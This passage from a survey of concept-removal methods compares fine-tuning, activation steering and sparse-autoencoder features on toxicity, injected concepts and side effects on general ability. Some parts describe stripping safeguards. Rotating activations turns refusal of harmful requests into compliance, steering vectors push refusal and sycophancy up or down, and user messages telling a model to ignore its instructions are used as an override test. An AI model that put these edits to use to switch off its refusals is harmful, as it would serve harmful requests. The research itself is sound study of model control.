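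The fine-tuning was very light, with rank-2 LoRA adapters on only the attention weights. The study's main text gives 30 training steps, but its appendix gives 30 epochs, or full passes through the data. At 15 texts per step, 30 steps would be slightly less than one pass. Macocco and colleagues chose these settings by testing them on injection concepts such as carrot, where a higher rank brought no benefit, and toxicity may need different settings.

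By comparison, Lu and colleagues trained on 21,000 examples to make their models refuse toxic prompts. This test also didn't include DPO, which did well in the detoxification experiments. A small supervised adapter removed less toxicity than steering here, but a stronger form of fine-tuning might have done better.

The prompting baseline was just as simple, and Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might work better. They tested no dictionary-based method, and toxicity was the only concept they removed.

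### Why perplexity is a poor guide

To check the judge, the researchers scored 1,200 injection texts and 200 toxicity texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their agreement with the judge was 0.78 on whether the concept was present, but only 0.46 on whether the text followed the instruction. In nearly half of their disagreements about the instruction, the judge gave full marks and the human rater gave 1, mostly because the model had answered a prompt such as "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief", which the human raters didn't accept as a proper answer. On toxicity, the judge matched the human rater on 172 of the 200 texts and was never more than one point away.

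Macocco and colleagues then compared measures that take less compute with the judge's scores, using the average for each of 48 combinations of model and method. The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0, so perplexity did not predict which combinations wrote more fluently.

A few of their examples show why:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.3 |
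| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 |
| A factual sentence about London | 14.4 |
| The literary opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

The worst text has the best perplexity score because it repeats itself. The question about the carrot's sound is grammatical but scores badly because it is odd and too short to give the scoring model much context for predicting each word. LoRA models that picked up the rather ornate style of their training sentences also scored worse, because their text was fluent but unpredictable.

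Goyal and colleagues avoided perplexity in their detoxification tests for a different reason: adversarial prompts can raise it. Perplexity was one of the main measures of language quality in the tests of PPLM, PaCE and several forms of preference training, so the fluency results from those tests are less certain than the toxicity results.

The best easily computed substitute for judged fluency was the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Its correlation with judged fluency was 0.81. The sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six distinct, so its ratio is 0.6. If the model writes the sentence twice, the ratio falls to 0.3.

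This measure works well here because steering damaged the text mainly by making it repetitive. It would miss the damage from a method that made sentences clumsy without repeating words, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it will be sensitive enough for better methods. It also falls as texts get longer, but this mattered little in the study because no continuation exceeded 100 tokens. Toxicity takes little compute to measure, since an ordinary toxicity classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge.

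### AxBench: 500 concepts to inject

The best-known comparison that includes dictionaries covers only concept injection. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, they generated 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't.

A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

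$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three is 0, so is $S$. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but an excellent answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. The table averages results over the two layers tested in each model. The last column shows how often each method beat the SAE on a concept, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Wins against the SAE |
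|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 94.5% |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | – |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a single direction to make the wanted answers more likely. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, which also uses one direction, so how the direction is found matters a great deal.

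Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor performance partly to their feature descriptions, which were generated automatically and tend to describe single words instead of broader ideas. For the smaller model, the SAEs were also trained on activations from the base version, because no SAEs existed for the instruction-tuned version.

To avoid relying on the bad descriptions, the researchers used labelled texts to choose the feature that best recognised each concept. The new features gave a higher value to a text with the concept than to one without it about 92% of the time, compared with about 70% for the original features. Yet the overall steering score stayed about the same, at 0.16.

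The improvement in detection may be the more relevant result for removal. Deleting an SAE feature removes only as much of a concept as the feature detects, so much of the concept will remain if detection is poor. AxBench doesn't test whether better detection leads to better deletion.

### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions. They took posts from eleven forums on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran the posts through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. After discarding features that had little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

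They then clamped each feature to a high value, added the SAE's reconstruction error back, and scored the answers as in AxBench. For several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't train it on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the forum tags than on the old descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The SAEs clearly did much better than before, but it is uncertain whether they caught up with fine-tuning.

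The method also starts with features and finds concepts that suit them. A developer who wants to remove a concept has to start with that concept and look for a matching feature, which may not exist.

In one example, with a "China" feature clamped high, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. In another, with an "alcohol" feature, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

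The judge was also wrong in some cases. For example, it gave no credit for the concept when a "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. Such errors would lower the SAEs' scores, but a small trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge was biased.

### A wider look at side effects

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods using SteerScope, a set of 15 measures. One measures whether the concept is present, and eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to attack prompts. The other three test how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The study used the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench and again only injected concepts.

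Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects by dividing each loss by the length of its scale and averaging the results. A result of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale. By this measure, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, trains a direction for every layer and varies the edit strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Prompting has smaller side effects but expresses the concept less strongly, so a user who needs a very strong effect might accept the larger side effects of A-PSR.

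The result hardly depends on weighting the eleven side effects equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The next table shows changes from the unedited model on English prompts, in points on scales from 0 to 2. The overall gain is calculated using the harmonic mean from AxBench.

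| Model and method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B, LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2B, SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
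| 9B, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 9B, SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

In the smaller model, both kinds of fine-tuning produced answers that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but were less relevant to the question. In the larger model, prompting scored best in every column. The difference of means scored poorly in both models. In the smaller one, it achieved less than a third of LoRA's concept gain and lost about nine times as much fluency.

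The rows for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts in the smaller model and 15 in the larger, compared with 50 for the other methods, so small differences from LoRA mean little. Yang and colleagues also ran both full fine-tuning and LoRA at a single strength.

Some of the loss of relevance probably comes from the training answers. The instructions for generating them required the concept to appear even if the answer then didn't fully make sense, so a model that imitates them well will give answers that are less relevant to the question. Training for concept removal doesn't have this problem, because an answer can leave out the concept and still make sense.

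The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. In a separate test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, LoRA's overall gain in the larger model was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the difference of means. Prompting needs no training examples and gained 1.06.

Answers lost more relevance in other languages. When Yang and colleagues switched to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the loss in the larger model rose from 0.19 to 0.51 with LoRA, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 with prompting.

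### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

In the experiments by Macocco and colleagues, steering almost stopped working on instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots. Concept scores were barely higher than without steering, and most of the text was indistinguishable from the unedited model's. The text stayed fluent mainly because steering had changed so little. Toxicity removal was less affected, and steering usually still had at least a mild effect there.

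The other comparisons suggest that how much instruction-tuned models resist steering depends on the method. AxBench and SteerScope used only instruction-tuned models, and the difference of means was weak there too. But A-PSR raised the concept score by well over a point on the same models, so they can be steered with a suitable direction and strength. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best values of any adjustable settings. The type of model may also matter, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 well with SAE features.

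Model size also has a mixed effect. Macocco and colleagues found that steering grew less effective as the Qwen models got larger, and suggest that larger models may have stronger tendencies that are harder to change. However, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors that still worked on a 27-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model. The vectors scored 1.27 out of 2 for injection, compared with 1.55 for prompting.

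### Suppressing ordinary concepts

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested removal, and their results disagree with those for toxicity. Their method, RePS, trains a vector so that adding it introduces a concept and projecting it out suppresses that concept. For the removal test, they applied the vector with a negative strength.

The test prompts encouraged the model to use the concept, and the prompting baseline added an instruction to avoid it. The score was the same harmonic mean as in AxBench, except that $2 - C$ replaced $C$, so an answer without the concept got the maximum for that component. The table shows results for the better of two ways of training the vector.

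| Model | Layer | Prompting | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 10 | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 20 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 31 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 22 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 24 | 1.26 | 1.03 |

Prompting scored highest every time, even though the researchers had developed the rival method. The score also includes fluency and relevance, which the toxicity comparison did not, so a vector couldn't score highest by producing gibberish.

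The ranking changed when the user's message told the model to ignore its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rule-like concepts, such as including a telephone number. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the best prompting baseline scored 0.28 and the RePS vector scored 0.73. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.43 and 0.87 respectively. In the two smaller models, the vector's advantage depended on the layer.

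This could explain much of the disagreement with Macocco and colleagues, whose toxicity prompts were also meant to provoke the behaviour that the instruction forbade. Other text in the prompt can outweigh an instruction, whereas a vector acts on the activations whatever the user writes. If this is right, prompting is better for ordinary requests, and editing activations is better when users try to override the instruction. But the two studies also differ in their models, concepts and scoring, so this is only a plausible explanation.

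### Why injection results may not carry over

One of several reasons to expect different rankings for injection and removal is that removal has to be more complete. Strengthening one form of abuse, such as swearing, is enough to make a model abusive, but an edit meant to stop the abuse also has to deal with threats, slurs and contempt. A single direction or feature can therefore be enough to inject a concept but leave much of it behind when used for removal.

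Edits that add a concept also differ in size from edits that remove one. Adding carrots to a story about a wedding pushes the activations somewhere they wouldn't otherwise go, and the same is true of nearly every other prompt. A removal edit can leave most texts unchanged. AxBench and SteerScope tested SAEs by adding a feature's vector, so their low scores for SAEs are weak evidence about how well SAEs remove concepts.

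Injecting a concept also often conflicts with the user's request. If a user asks for directions and the method injects the concept of carrots, a stronger injection tends to make the answer less relevant. Removal creates this conflict only when the request calls for the unwanted concept, so a method that scores badly on relevance in an injection test may still keep answers relevant when it removes a concept.

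An instruction to write about carrots and an instruction to avoid them both put the word "carrots" in the prompt. The mention helps inject the concept but might make it harder to remove. None of these comparisons isolates that effect.

Most of these arguments suggest that injection tests underestimate how well activation editing removes concepts. The toxicity results fit this, but the suppression results for ordinary concepts don't, at least when nobody tries to override the instruction.

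### The missing comparison

No independent study seems to compare fine-tuning, editing along a single direction and dictionary-based deletion on the same removal task. Macocco and colleagues left out dictionaries, and Wu, Yu and colleagues tested neither LoRA nor SAEs for removal. The detoxification experiment by Goyal and colleagues comes closest, but they were testing their own SAE method and didn't measure the fluency of the competing methods. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) compares LoRA, several single directions and SAE-based steering on five behavioural concepts, but it was also written by the developers of one of the methods.

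*GAPS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer only when the context calls for it, includes tests of removing seven everyday concepts, including football, cloud and baby. For each concept, the researchers used 700 texts that contained it and 700 about the others, and a judge model checked whether the concept still appeared. A broader test could use the same task to compare a well-trained LoRA or DPO model, a difference of means and a dictionary, each at several strengths, with a judge also rating fluency.

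## How general ability falls as the edit grows stronger

Several studies have raised the edit strength in steps and measured what else changed along with the concept.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, covered the widest range. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards fifty behaviours, from double spacing to talking like a pirate, by adding a difference-of-means vector at strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell steeply throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Past the peak, a stronger edit therefore weakened the behaviour as well as coherence and relevance, as the formula of Xu and colleagues predicts. The results don't show the slow initial decline that the quadratic-loss theorem predicts, though a strength of 1 may already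 be large on this scale. Most of these edits added a behaviour rather than removing one, and Bas and Novak didn't test unrelated tasks.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measures how toxicity changes with the strength of the edit. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to insult the people users mention. They then added a vector pointing from toxic to non-toxic activations, scaled by the strength of the edit. At a strength of 3, the non-toxicity score rose from 19.6 to 85.0 out of 100, close to the 89.2 that the model reached with a civil system prompt. A judge model also rated the edited text as slightly more coherent than the insulting text it replaced.

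The edit made the model much worse at ordinary requests, despite its excellent results on those two measures. A judge compared the edited and unedited models' answers to the general requests in AlpacaEval. An edit that does no harm should win about 50% of the time, but this one won 37% at a strength of 1, 6% at 3 and 1% at 4. Herbster and colleagues measured toxicity at layer 26 and AlpacaEval at layer 29, so the two results don't describe exactly the same edit, but the three-layer difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

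### Choosing a strength under a limit

A developer can instead decide in advance how much ability to give up. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried this with Contrastive Activation Addition on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, Raj pushed seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, both up (injection) and down (removal), for a total of 56 cases.

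For each behaviour and model, Raj first found the layer where the vector had the most effect, then tried four strengths in each direction. Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while lowering scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Raj applied this limit to the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, then checked the chosen setting, unchanged, on new questions.

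| Loss allowed | Cases with an edit to test | Kept the effect | Stayed within the limit | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages exclude cases where Raj's rule selected no edit. With a 1-point limit, there were 32 such cases, so only 9 of all 56 cases (16%) ended with a usable edit. That share was 71% with a 3-point limit and 77% with a 5-point limit.

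Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to statistical uncertainty, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit corrects 2.5% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2.5% wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points either way, so the edit fails. The jump between 1 and 3 points therefore reflects both real damage and the test's limited precision.

Llama 3.1 often came closest to the limit on MMLU, while the other three models often came closest on HellaSwag. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed some of the damage.

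### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj also ran tests that had not been used to choose the edit strength. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests. However, this test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Mathematics problems may be more sensitive to editing than multiple-choice questions because they take several steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer.

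Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. The rise tended to be greater for larger edits, with a rank correlation of 0.82 when Raj measured the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's usual length.

The hallucination direction worked reasonably well in a multiple-choice test. Raj used it to push the models away from hallucination on 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions. The average probability of the true answer rose by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. It fell by 1.8 points in Qwen 2.5, which could be chance.

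This success didn't carry over to free text. Raj had the models answer 24 open questions per behaviour, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Pushed down | No edit | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Removal worked well for sycophancy and somewhat for refusal. Hallucination scores rose slightly whichever direction Raj applied the edit. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so the small increase may mean little, but there is no sign that the edit reduced hallucination.

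When Raj pushed Llama 3.1 away from refusal, the model also failed to finish its free-text answers to 7 of the 24 prompts, even with room for 4,096 tokens. Pushing it towards hallucination left 5 answers unfinished. A multiple-choice test could not have detected this failure. Raj dropped the affected prompts before the judging, so the scores in the table look a little better than they should.

### Steering with dictionary features

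In the best-known early test on a model in public use, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features to reduce social biases. According to the summary in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), extreme steering strengths made the text less coherent, and the edits had unpredictable effects on things other than their target. How well the edits worked varied widely between features and between tests.

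Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in plain language, and Auto Steer generates texts with and without it, finds the SAE features that distinguish them and calculates a new value for each feature. The researchers compared Auto Steer with stating the behaviour in the prompt. They had two Llama models answer 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, after reasoning in writing, and used GPT-4o mini to score behaviour and coherence up to 5.

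| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| 70B, no control | 3.09 | 4.94 | 86% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points in the small model and 13 in the large one. The SteerScope comparison showed the same trade-off.

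Two details make the comparison less one-sided, though. In the large model, prompting preserved accuracy partly because it barely changed the model's behaviour, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the requested format, so some of the lost points reflect broken text, and the model may still have been able to answer correctly.

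Most of the 14 targets were styles to add, such as being funny or motivational, so this is evidence about injecting concepts. Scores were lowest for some styles that exam answers normally lack. With Auto Steer, the small model scored 32% when steered to be humorous and 33% when steered to be emotional, compared with 61% for concise.

Sprejer and colleagues used only the default strength, so a weaker setting might have kept most of the effect with much less loss of general ability. The result is still a useful warning, because a customer would start with the default.

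### How a strong edit causes mistakes

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced part of the loss to attention. When a model processes a token, each attention head computes a query vector $q$ for that token and a key vector $k_j$ for every token $j$ it can attend to. The score $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, determines how much the head attends to token $j$.

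They studied edits that add $\lambda r$ to the query, where $r$ is the concept direction and $\lambda$ the edit strength. This changes each score by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Attention depends only on the differences between scores. In practice the keys differ, so the edit changes some scores more than others and attention shifts. Suppose a problem contains a price with a score of 2 and one other token with a score of 0. The price gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, of the attention. If the edit raises the other token's score by 1.5 more than the price's, the price's share drops to 62%.

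The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made this sort of mistake after an edit that injected power-seeking. Given a problem about a $15 pizza delivery, it wrote that "the cost of the pizza is not provided". On 100 GSM8K problems, the edit lowered its accuracy from 75% to 53%. The edited model wrote in 11 answers that information was missing when it wasn't, an error the unedited model never made.

Their remedy, SKOP, removes the parts of the vector that pull attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, but only in the 20% of attention heads most at risk. At the same strength, accuracy recovered to 70%, the model falsely complained of missing information once, and the power-seeking score barely changed (2.43 compared with 2.50). Much of the damage in this experiment was therefore not needed to produce the effect.

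Longer prompts made the problem worse. In another injection test, the edit was meant to make the model put its answer in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in a long text. At 2,000 tokens, the model found the fact 99.5% of the time with or without SKOP's correction. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 72.6% with the ordinary edit and 88.2% with SKOP, compared with 97.8% for the unedited model. Tests that use short questions can miss this loss.

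All this concerns edits to the queries. Editing the whole activation also changes the keys and everything later layers compute, so attention is probably only part of the explanation in that case.

### Editing only when the concept appears

The most obvious way to protect unrelated tasks is to leave their activations unchanged. Goyal and colleagues subtracted a toxic feature's vector only where the feature was active. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) adds its steering vector only if the activation is similar enough to a second vector, which represents the context where the edit should apply.

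Herbster and colleagues use a classifier to decide for each token. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 pointing from dishonest to honest activations, and let $\rho = h \cdot v$ be the token's position along it. The classifier supplies a boundary $m$. Tokens at or above it stay as they are, and a token below it moves in one of two ways:

$$\text{target: } h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v$$

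The target version moves every such token to the same position $s$, well inside the honest range. The mirror version moves each token in proportion to its distance below the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$, the token lands the same distance above the boundary, and larger values of $\alpha$ push it further.

If the boundary is 0 and the target is 10, a token at −0.5 is borderline and one at −5 is clearly dishonest. The target edit moves them by 10.5 and 15, so the borderline token moves 70% as far as the dishonest one. The mirror edit with $\alpha = 1$ moves them by 1 and 10, so the borderline token moves only 10% as far.

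In the removal test, Llama 3.3 was given a role in which it had made a serious mistake and was told to hide it. The table shows honesty and coherence scores from that test, out of 100, and MMLU accuracy with the same edits.

| Edit | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

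The mirror edit lowered the MMLU score by about 3 points, and the target edit lowered it by 16, more than the fixed addition it was supposed to improve on. Herbster and colleagues found that ordinary text, including exam questions, fell around or just below the honesty boundary in this model, so both edits corrected it as if it were dishonest. The mirror edit made a small correction and the target edit a very large one.

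On Qwen3.6-27B, the target edit reduced performance by only 0.6 points, so the failure depends on where neutral text falls in a particular model, which a developer can check before choosing a boundary. In Llama, the mirror edit also restored less honesty than the target edit, so neither edit is better on every measure. Coherence scores would have been a poor guide to these differences, since all three edits scored within two points of each other.

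Both selective edits did much better on toxicity. They raised Llama's non-toxicity score to 83.1 (target) and 79.0 (mirror), slightly below fixed addition's 85.0. Their AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. This is the best evidence here that an edit can remove toxicity without much loss of general ability, although it again combines measurements from two layers and comes from the methods' developers.

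The methods also differed in long conversations. In a test of removing coldness towards distressed users, fixed addition made Llama increasingly repetitive, with the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rising from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while the mirror edit stayed stable.

Choosing how many layers to edit for each prompt seems to help less. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, built a gate that edits up to five layers and stops when editing more would add little. The gate kept nearly all the effect of always editing three layers, but most of the improvement in fluency came from one of their configurations.

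### Rotating the activation

Models rescale activations to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step, so adding a long vector also shrinks everything else in the activation. An edit that preserves the activation's length, or norm, avoids this.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) do it by rotation. They choose a plane that contains the concept direction $b_1$ and a perpendicular direction $b_2$. If $p$ is the part of the activation that lies in this plane, they replace it with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle $\theta$:

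$$h' = h - p + \lVert p\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Suppose $p$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. Orthogonal projection deletes the first entry, leaving (0, 4). Rotation to 90° gives (0, 5), which also has no component along the concept direction but keeps the original length. Subtracting 10 from the first entry gives (−7, 4), which has a length of about 8.1. Rotation uses an angle in place of an edit strength, and no angle can make the activation longer.

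The second direction, $b_2$, matters because rotation moves whatever was along $b_1$ into $b_2$, which can strengthen another concept. Vu and Nguyen choose $b_2$ by applying PCA to the directions for the same concept at different layers, hoping that the plane contains little besides that concept.

Researchers tested refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by rotating the activations through a full circle in 10° steps. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back, so the rotation covered both adding and removing refusal. Scores on six short benchmarks hardly changed in most models, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did worse on all six between 160° and 280°.

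Those benchmark results come from an adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if it points towards refusal. Activations from harmless prompts tend to point the other way, so the edit may have barely changed the activations for many exam questions. The flat curves may therefore be stronger evidence for conditional editing than for rotation. Without the condition, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, and Llama produced stray refusals in several languages. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions, too few to detect a loss of a few points.

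Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik compared several of these designs on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the table, the first score combines truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA. The second averages results on four unrelated tests, covering instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics. This second score is also averaged over edits for truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to accept correction, so most of the edits injected a behaviour.

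| Method | TruthfulQA | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| CAST (conditional) | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| Adaptive rotation | 56.9 | 49.7 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |

Plain addition had the largest effect and did the most damage. The two older protective designs preserved more ability but lost much of the effect, and SKOP, the researchers' own method, had the best balance. A careful developer would probably see smaller gaps, because the researchers chose each strength for maximum effect without limiting the damage. They also applied plain addition at every layer, whereas Raj and Herbster and colleagues edited one layer.

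### Curves for fine-tuning

In that comparison, LoRA lost about 25 points on the unrelated tests for a modest gain in truthfulness. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik also report that the general ability of models tuned with LoRA fell steadily as they added training data. This trend uses the amount of data in place of edit strength, and it again mostly concerns adding behaviours.

Two earlier experiments varied the strength of fine-tuning more directly, but Riemer and colleagues were teaching new skills rather than removing concepts, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure performance on unrelated tasks.

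None of these experiments plots concept removal by fine-tuning against general ability. A developer could easily produce such a curve by training one LoRA adapter against toxicity, then, without retraining, scaling it up and down as Xu and colleagues did and measuring toxicity, MMLU and free text at each strength.

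## What inspection of the network shows after removal

A model that no longer writes insults may have lost the ability or may just have stopped using it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with output tests, so they also look inside the network. They train classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept in the activations, and they run ablations, in which they delete part of an activation and measure how the output changes.

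### Fine-tuning mostly bypasses toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO, the training on pairs of answers, changes inside GPT-2 Medium. The output of a feed-forward network is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i s_i v_i, \qquad s_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $k_i$ determines which inputs switch neuron $i$ on, and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron then adds to the activation. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 labelled comments and looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed the same way as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.

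DPO cut the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, which kept the toxic neurons from activating. Suppose the shift moves $k_i \cdot x$ from 2 to −2. With GPT-2's function $f$, $s_i$ falls from about 1.95 to −0.05, so the neuron adds almost nothing even though its own weights have not changed.

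Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Mistral after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their own method, DINM, edits the toxic layer directly, but it lowered the measured toxicity of that layer's weights by only 2.72%.

Later work kept the idea of a bypass but found that the toxic neurons explain little of it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models that had not been trained for safety and set chosen neurons to the average values they had after DPO, without changing anything else. The table shows how much of DPO's effect this reproduced, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

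| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share from the 256 most toxic neurons | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Share from four large groups of neurons | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Perplexity before DPO | 21.8 | 7.0 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Perplexity after DPO | 23.3 | 14.7 | 172 | 7.5 |

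The four groups cover neurons that point towards or away from toxicity, with positive or negative values of $s_i$. DPO slightly turns down the neurons that point towards toxicity and slightly turns up those that point away from it. Shares can exceed 100% because the groups leave out the neurons that DPO pushed in the wrong direction, which made up nearly half of the total.

An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons switching off. That figure measures movement along the probe's direction, so it isn't directly comparable to the shares in the table, which measure toxicity in the text.

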